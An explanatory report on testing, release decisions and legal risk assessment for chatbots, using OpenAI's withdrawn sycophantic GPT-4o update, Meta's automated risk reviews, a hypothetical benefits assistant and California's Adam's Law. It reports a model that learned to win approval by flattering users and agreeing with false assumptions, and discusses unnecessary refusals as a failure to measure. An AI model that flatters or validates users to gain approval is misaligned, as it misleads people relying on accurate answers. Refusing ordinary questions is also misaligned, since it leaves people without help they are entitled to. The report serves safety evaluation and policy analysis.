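In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed most of its checks, then withdrew it within days. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

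According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required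 for release specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the update "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

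The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on ratings similar to the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI had used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it relied on satisfaction scores, because a claimant who says "I've got three months to appeal, haven't I?" may be pleased with an assistant that wrongly agrees. Some of the 300 test questions should contain false assumptions like this one.

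OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

A short delay to investigate a vague worry is easier to defend than an indefinite one, which would give every tester a veto. If an adviser says that the benefits assistant seems "too keen to agree", the team could spend three days writing 50 prompts in which claimants are confidently wrong, then decide whether to launch based on the results.

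Kirgis and colleagues later found that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but still flattered users and rarely challenged them. Their study can't show whether the new release process caused the improvement.

### Setting the release criteria in advance

Without release criteria, a team that has already announced a date can easily persuade itself that whatever failure rate it finds is acceptable. Google's guidance recommends setting targets based on how likely people are to encounter each kind of failure and how much harm it would do.

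The agency might agree on these criteria before it sees any results:

| Risk | Criterion | Who can delay the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadlines | None in 300 new questions for each priority group | Head of appeals |
| Saved conversations | No trace on the tablet or in the account after any test | Head of safeguarding |
| Inaccessible source passage | Every screen-reader user in the final trial can find it | Lead designer |
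| Unnecessary refusals | No more than 2% of ordinary questions go unanswered | Head of advice services |

The last row prevents the assistant from passing the first by refusing to answer. Google calls this measure the "blank response rate". The agency should count evasive replies too.

Allowing no failures can be too strict. An assistant that gets 0.5% of deadlines wrong meets a 1% target, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions. The team could instead ask about 475 questions and allow one mistake, which gives roughly the same assurance that the failure rate is below 1%. The team has to choose between these tests before starting, because adding 175 questions only after a failure is another way of changing the standard after seeing the results.

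Ordinary code controls whether the assistant saves anything, so engineers can check every route by which a conversation might reach the tablet or account, instead of relying on this kind of sampling. Finding any trace of a conversation in either place is enough to stop the launch.

### Who can stop a launch

A release criterion offers little protection if the person who wants to launch can waive it. Meta has recently shifted release decisions towards its product teams.

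In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve updates to Meta's platforms before the updates could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team would then confirm that it had met them. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but human review would no longer be the default.

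Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy executive, said automation could reduce duplicated work but needed human checks. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, warned that product teams aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

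Meta went ahead with using AI in its risk reviews. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported in October that AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing the decisions later, while people would still review "high or novel risk" products. Protti (2026), the executive in charge, wrote in March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was now at the core of the programme. He said it finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and catches possible problems during development, making reviews faster and more accurate.

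Using software to find missed requirements is sensible, but the weak point is deciding which projects are low-risk, because that determines whether a person reviews them before launch. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", so a questionnaire answered honestly by its developers might well have sent it to automated review. A later audit could find the mistake only after people had used the product. Meta could measure this risk by having people review a random sample of "low-risk" projects before launch, without seeing the software's decision, and publishing how often the reviewers disagreed with it.

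There is little public evidence that reviewers have stopped a launch, at Meta or elsewhere. Allyn and Bond don't report how often Meta's assessors withheld approval under the old system. At OpenAI, testers could raise concerns but the company launched anyway, and its promise to block future launches doesn't show that it has blocked any. According to the court documents about Meta's companion chatbots, staff who wanted stronger protections for children lost the argument.

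An outsider can at least check whether the authority exists. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and questions to check whether those people did their part. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but they don't show that the method prevents harm.

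For the benefits assistant, an outsider could ask the head of appeals how they would delay the launch. If the answer is "I would raise it with the minister's office", the head of appeals doesn't have the power to delay it. The agency should require anyone who overrules a delay to sign a written explanation, which it should then publish. A minister could still launch a faulty assistant, but couldn't later blame the testers.

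### When to test again

A launch decision applies only to the product the team tested and the people it expected to serve, so more than product updates and complaints should trigger a fresh review. *Human layer of AI* (Runyon, 2026) lists expansion to a new region as a trigger, and the agency should add two more: offering the product in a new language and any plan to close the telephone line.

Some changes are unannounced. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model name through the same API two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The agency therefore needs to run tests on a schedule, even when nobody thinks anything has changed. A weekly run of 100 deadline questions would probably catch a reversal like that one, though it would miss a small decline.

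Before launch, the team also needs to practise withdrawing the assistant. OpenAI could change its system prompt overnight but needed about a day to restore the old model. The agency's rehearsal should include a Sunday evening, when the person with the password may be away and the telephone line is closed.

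## Disclosure to users and legal duties to assess risk

By launch, the agency will know a lot about how the assistant fails, and other people need some of that information. A claimant needs a few sentences about it before she asks her question. Researchers, and other agencies thinking of buying the assistant, need test results and a list of known failures. A regulator needs the whole assessment, including the harms the agency decided to accept.

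### Notices for users

Laws on chatbot notices usually begin by requiring that users be told they are talking to a machine. SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise believe it was human. They must also have a protocol on suicide and self-harm and, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), report to the state every year. The EU AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

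Most claimants will guess that the benefits assistant is AI, but they are less likely to know what it can't do, what it stores or how to complain. The agency could cover all of this in a short notice: "I'm an AI, not a person. I can explain benefit rules, but I can't decide your claim and I sometimes make mistakes. I don't save this chat unless you ask me to. To report a mistake or speak to an adviser, ring this number." The voice version should read the notice aloud.

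There is little evidence that such notices change what people do, as Stanley and Lettie noted of disclaimers. SB 243 is too new to provide that evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, includes a complaint from the trade group TechNet that there is no empirical record of whether SB 243 is working.

The agency could test its own notice before launch by giving volunteers an invented decision letter and an assistant that states the wrong deadline. It could show the notice to a random half of them and count how many in each half act on the deadline without checking the letter. If 40% do so without the notice, the agency would need about 360 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. It should also ask the volunteers what the assistant stores, since people can read a notice without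 understanding it.

### What researchers and buyers need

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing its tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. A buyer trying to predict failures in its own product needs to know which version the developer tested, which interface and how many cases the tests used, and what counted as a pass.

Some of the results that companies publish about users in crisis are more useful than others for assessing risk. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.5 separately on single messages and longer scenarios, so a buyer can see where the model is weaker. OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in long conversations without giving a starting point, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

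The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for the businesses that build on them. But the supplier can't report how often the agency's assistant gets an appeal deadline wrong, because it has never tested the assistant. So the agency should publish its own card, giving the highest plausible rate of wrong deadlines overall and for each group of claimants.

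### What Adam's Law requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots are exempt, so a Californian version of the benefits assistant would probably fall outside the law. The agency could still borrow from it.

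Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. The exemption is partial, since the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) still requires a company that bars children to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

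An operator that allows children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

For each one, the operator summarises the results of any tests. It also outlines its methods, cites the public benchmarks it consulted and describes any child safety experts who helped develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has identified.

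The definition of harm covers only harm caused by the child's own use of the chatbot, so it leaves out some of the people in the agency's table. An operator doesn't have to assess whether an adult could use the chatbot to write grooming messages, or whether a wrong answer to a parent could lead to a child losing free school meals.

The operator also decides whether an update "materially changes" the chatbot and therefore needs an assessment. OpenAI might have concluded that its sycophantic GPT-4o update wasn't a material change. The law also sets no pass mark, so an operator could find that its chatbot mishandles one crisis in ten, take some reasonable steps and still launch it.

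Other duties apply whatever the assessment finds. By default, the chatbot can't carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including expressing romantic interest in a child, using excessive flattery and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot.

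If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents, but the law allows either step. The law also bars notifying a parent when that would put the child at risk of serious harm, such as when the parent is the danger.

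The law also requires controls that children and parents can find, understand and use. Operators must test these controls with representative samples of both groups and document their design decisions. This is one of the few laws that treat controls users can't find as a safety problem. But it doesn't name a technical standard such as WCAG or specifically require the samples to include disabled children.

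Anyone, not just the user, must be able to report an incident to the operator, so a teacher or grandparent could report a conversation that a child would never complain about.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, published child safety policies, default settings, crisis protocols and limits on advertising |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of controls with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a public complaints system |
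| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audit of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits extend to operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue |

A large operator that launches its first companion chatbot after January 2029 needs an audit before launch. It then needs another audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

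The law contains two versions of the audit section. Only the longer one sets rules on auditors' independence and makes the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The shorter one applies if AB 1405, a separate law on registering AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September, so the shorter version will probably apply.

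Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm, but only over failures in the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or limits on the chatbot's behaviour. They can't sue over a skipped risk assessment. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that amendments made days before the final vote narrowed families' right to sue.

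### Objections from both sides

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five business groups about an early version of the bill, argued that emotional harm to a "reasonable child" was too vague because children of different ages and temperaments react differently. Legislators kept the phrase. Two auditors could disagree about a borderline case, but the list of 14 behaviours gives operators something more concrete to test.

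The Chamber also objected to annual assessments and punitive damages, and the final law includes neither. A group representing startups said that audits would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, and those companies won a delay until 2032. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Some of those chatbots will come from small companies, which the delay exempts from audits for five years.

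TechNet argued that fixed time limits make little sense, especially for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork, when the law also requires operators to assess each product's risks. The limits could also exclude disabled students who type slowly or rely on the chatbot to simplify reading, because they may need more than two hours and the law makes no exception for them. A parent could extend the limit, but only by linking an account.

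Some advocates thought the bill was too weak. A teachers' union wanted to ban chatbots from simulating emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final text covers romance, claims of a special relationship and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but it doesn't ban simulated friendship outright. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to apply to adults too.

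The most important disagreement is whether to regulate a company's process or its results. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a child. The enacted law replaces that general duty with specific required steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to children and publish their test results.

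OpenAI supported the final bill. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) welcomed the risk assessments and audits but praised lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI says helps it recognise worrying patterns. The law allows for this by letting operators carry over information needed to keep a child safe.

### Which laws require assessment before launch

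| Law | What it covers | Is an assessment due before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (California) | Companion chatbots open to children | Yes, from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to judge eligibility for benefits | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU Digital Services Act | The strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on the service's risks, and at least once a year |
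| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content with one another | Before a significant change, but a new service has three months after it opens |
| Australia's online safety codes and standards | Illegal and age-restricted material on many kinds of service, including some chatbots | For some new services |

In all of these, the company or public body does the assessment itself. None requires a public authority to test an ordinary chatbot before people can use it.

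If the agency were in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably apply to the eligibility checker but not to the page finder or rule explainer. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must describe who the system could affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The agency's table and pathways would supply much of this. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so an agency would need to check the current start date.

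On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's new duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). It has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land (2026). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising ChatGPT, including how rules written for search engines will apply to a long private conversation with somebody in distress.

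In Britain, a chatbot that talks to one person at a time can fall outside the Online Safety Act. On 8 December 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the regulator, Ofcom, would enforce rules on illegal content across chatbots, image and video generators, and coding tools. These rules would not cover the benefits assistant's most common serious harm, giving a wrong appeal deadline, because that isn't illegal content.

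### Accessibility law

Accessibility laws usually require the service itself to be usable by people with disabilities, rather than requiring a risk assessment. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to services such as online shopping and consumer banking, so a bank that answers customers through a chatbot has to make the chatbot accessible too. Very small service companies are exempt. Public agencies in the EU have similar duties under a separate directive on public websites and apps.

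In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments and many private businesses. A 2024 rule makes WCAG 2.1 level AA the standard for state and local government websites and apps, with deadlines that depend on the size of the population served. The rule also covers content that contractors provide, so a benefits agency would be responsible for an inaccessible chat window even if a supplier built it. The regulations set no equivalent technical standard for private businesses, so more is left for courts to decide.

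These laws protect people in a way that risk assessments can't, because a blind claimant doesn't have to show that anyone foresaw the problem. But they work best for faults in the interface. An accessible chat window can still give a deaf claimant worse answers than it gives a hearing claimant. That problem is a matter for discrimination law and the agency's own tests.

### Confidential or public

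The Chamber of Commerce warned that publishing detailed assessments would discourage honesty, because companies would expect their words to be used against them in lawsuits. This objection is serious because the agency's assessment is useful only if staff feel able to write "we think an abusive partner could read this". Publishing every detail would also show abusers and fraudsters where the product is weak.

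A company that keeps its risk assessments completely secret has little to lose by doing them poorly. The public learned of Meta's rules on chatbots flirting with children through a leak, and of staff warnings about its companion chatbots through a court case.

Adam's Law leans towards confidentiality. The operator must publish a general child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit, but doesn't have to publish its risk assessment or test results. The Attorney General receives a fuller summary and can ask for the audit report only "for cause". An earlier version would have let approved researchers study anonymised audit data and let people who report incidents see other reports, but both provisions were removed.

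The Digital Services Act is more open, requiring the largest services to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, though they can remove confidential information. The benefits agency spends public money and has no competitors, so it could go further. It could publish its list of harms, test results and release criteria, and share details that would help an abuser only with the regulator.

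### Better design or more paperwork

Nobody has yet shown that compulsory assessments make chatbots safer. Adam's Law hasn't taken effect, and ChatGPT's first assessment under the Digital Services Act isn't due until the end of December. The best available evidence, from online platforms, isn't encouraging.

In *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the chair cites an Ofcom report on the law's duties to protect children. Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties took effect. Nine months is a short time to redesign a large platform, exposure might have risen without the duties, and the finding covers all of them, not just risk assessment. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies quickly reduce a risk once they have assessed it.

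The British government is now adding more specific measures. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced codes that recommend software to detect new images of child sexual abuse, as well as bans for users who share them. A regulator can check whether a platform has installed such software much more easily than it can judge whether the platform's risk assessment was thoughtful.

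European platforms have published risk reports since late 2024. These reports can show which safeguards a company says it has, but not whether the law caused the company to add them, because there is no comparable group of large European platforms exempt from reporting. The Chamber of Commerce says that audits under the Act have cost businesses millions of dollars and that each one starts as soon as the previous one ends. Its members would rather avoid audits, and cost alone doesn't show that an audit is useless. But staff who are always preparing for an audit have less time to fix the problems already found.

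ChatGPT for Teens shows why finding a risk may not be enough. OpenAI launched it in August 2026 with extra safeguards. In October, Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline or professional. Common Sense Media had little reason to be hostile to OpenAI, since the two had worked together on a proposed child safety law earlier that year.

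Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a mandatory assessment would probably have caught the fault before launch. But OpenAI had publicly described weaknesses in ChatGPT's crisis responses a year earlier, so it already knew where to look for faults. Requiring a minimum score on realistic conversations before launch would have been more likely to change the outcome than another document identifying the risk.

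Assessments can become paperwork when a team writes them after the decisions are made. Nahar and colleagues, for example, observed data scientists filling in templates to satisfy clients. An auditor could check for this by choosing five harms from the benefits agency's assessment and asking to see the design before and after each entry. For the entry on the wrong deadline, the agency should be able to show that it moved the official passage out of a panel that screen readers couldn't reach. If every entry dates from the week before launch and no design changed, the assessment didn't protect anyone.
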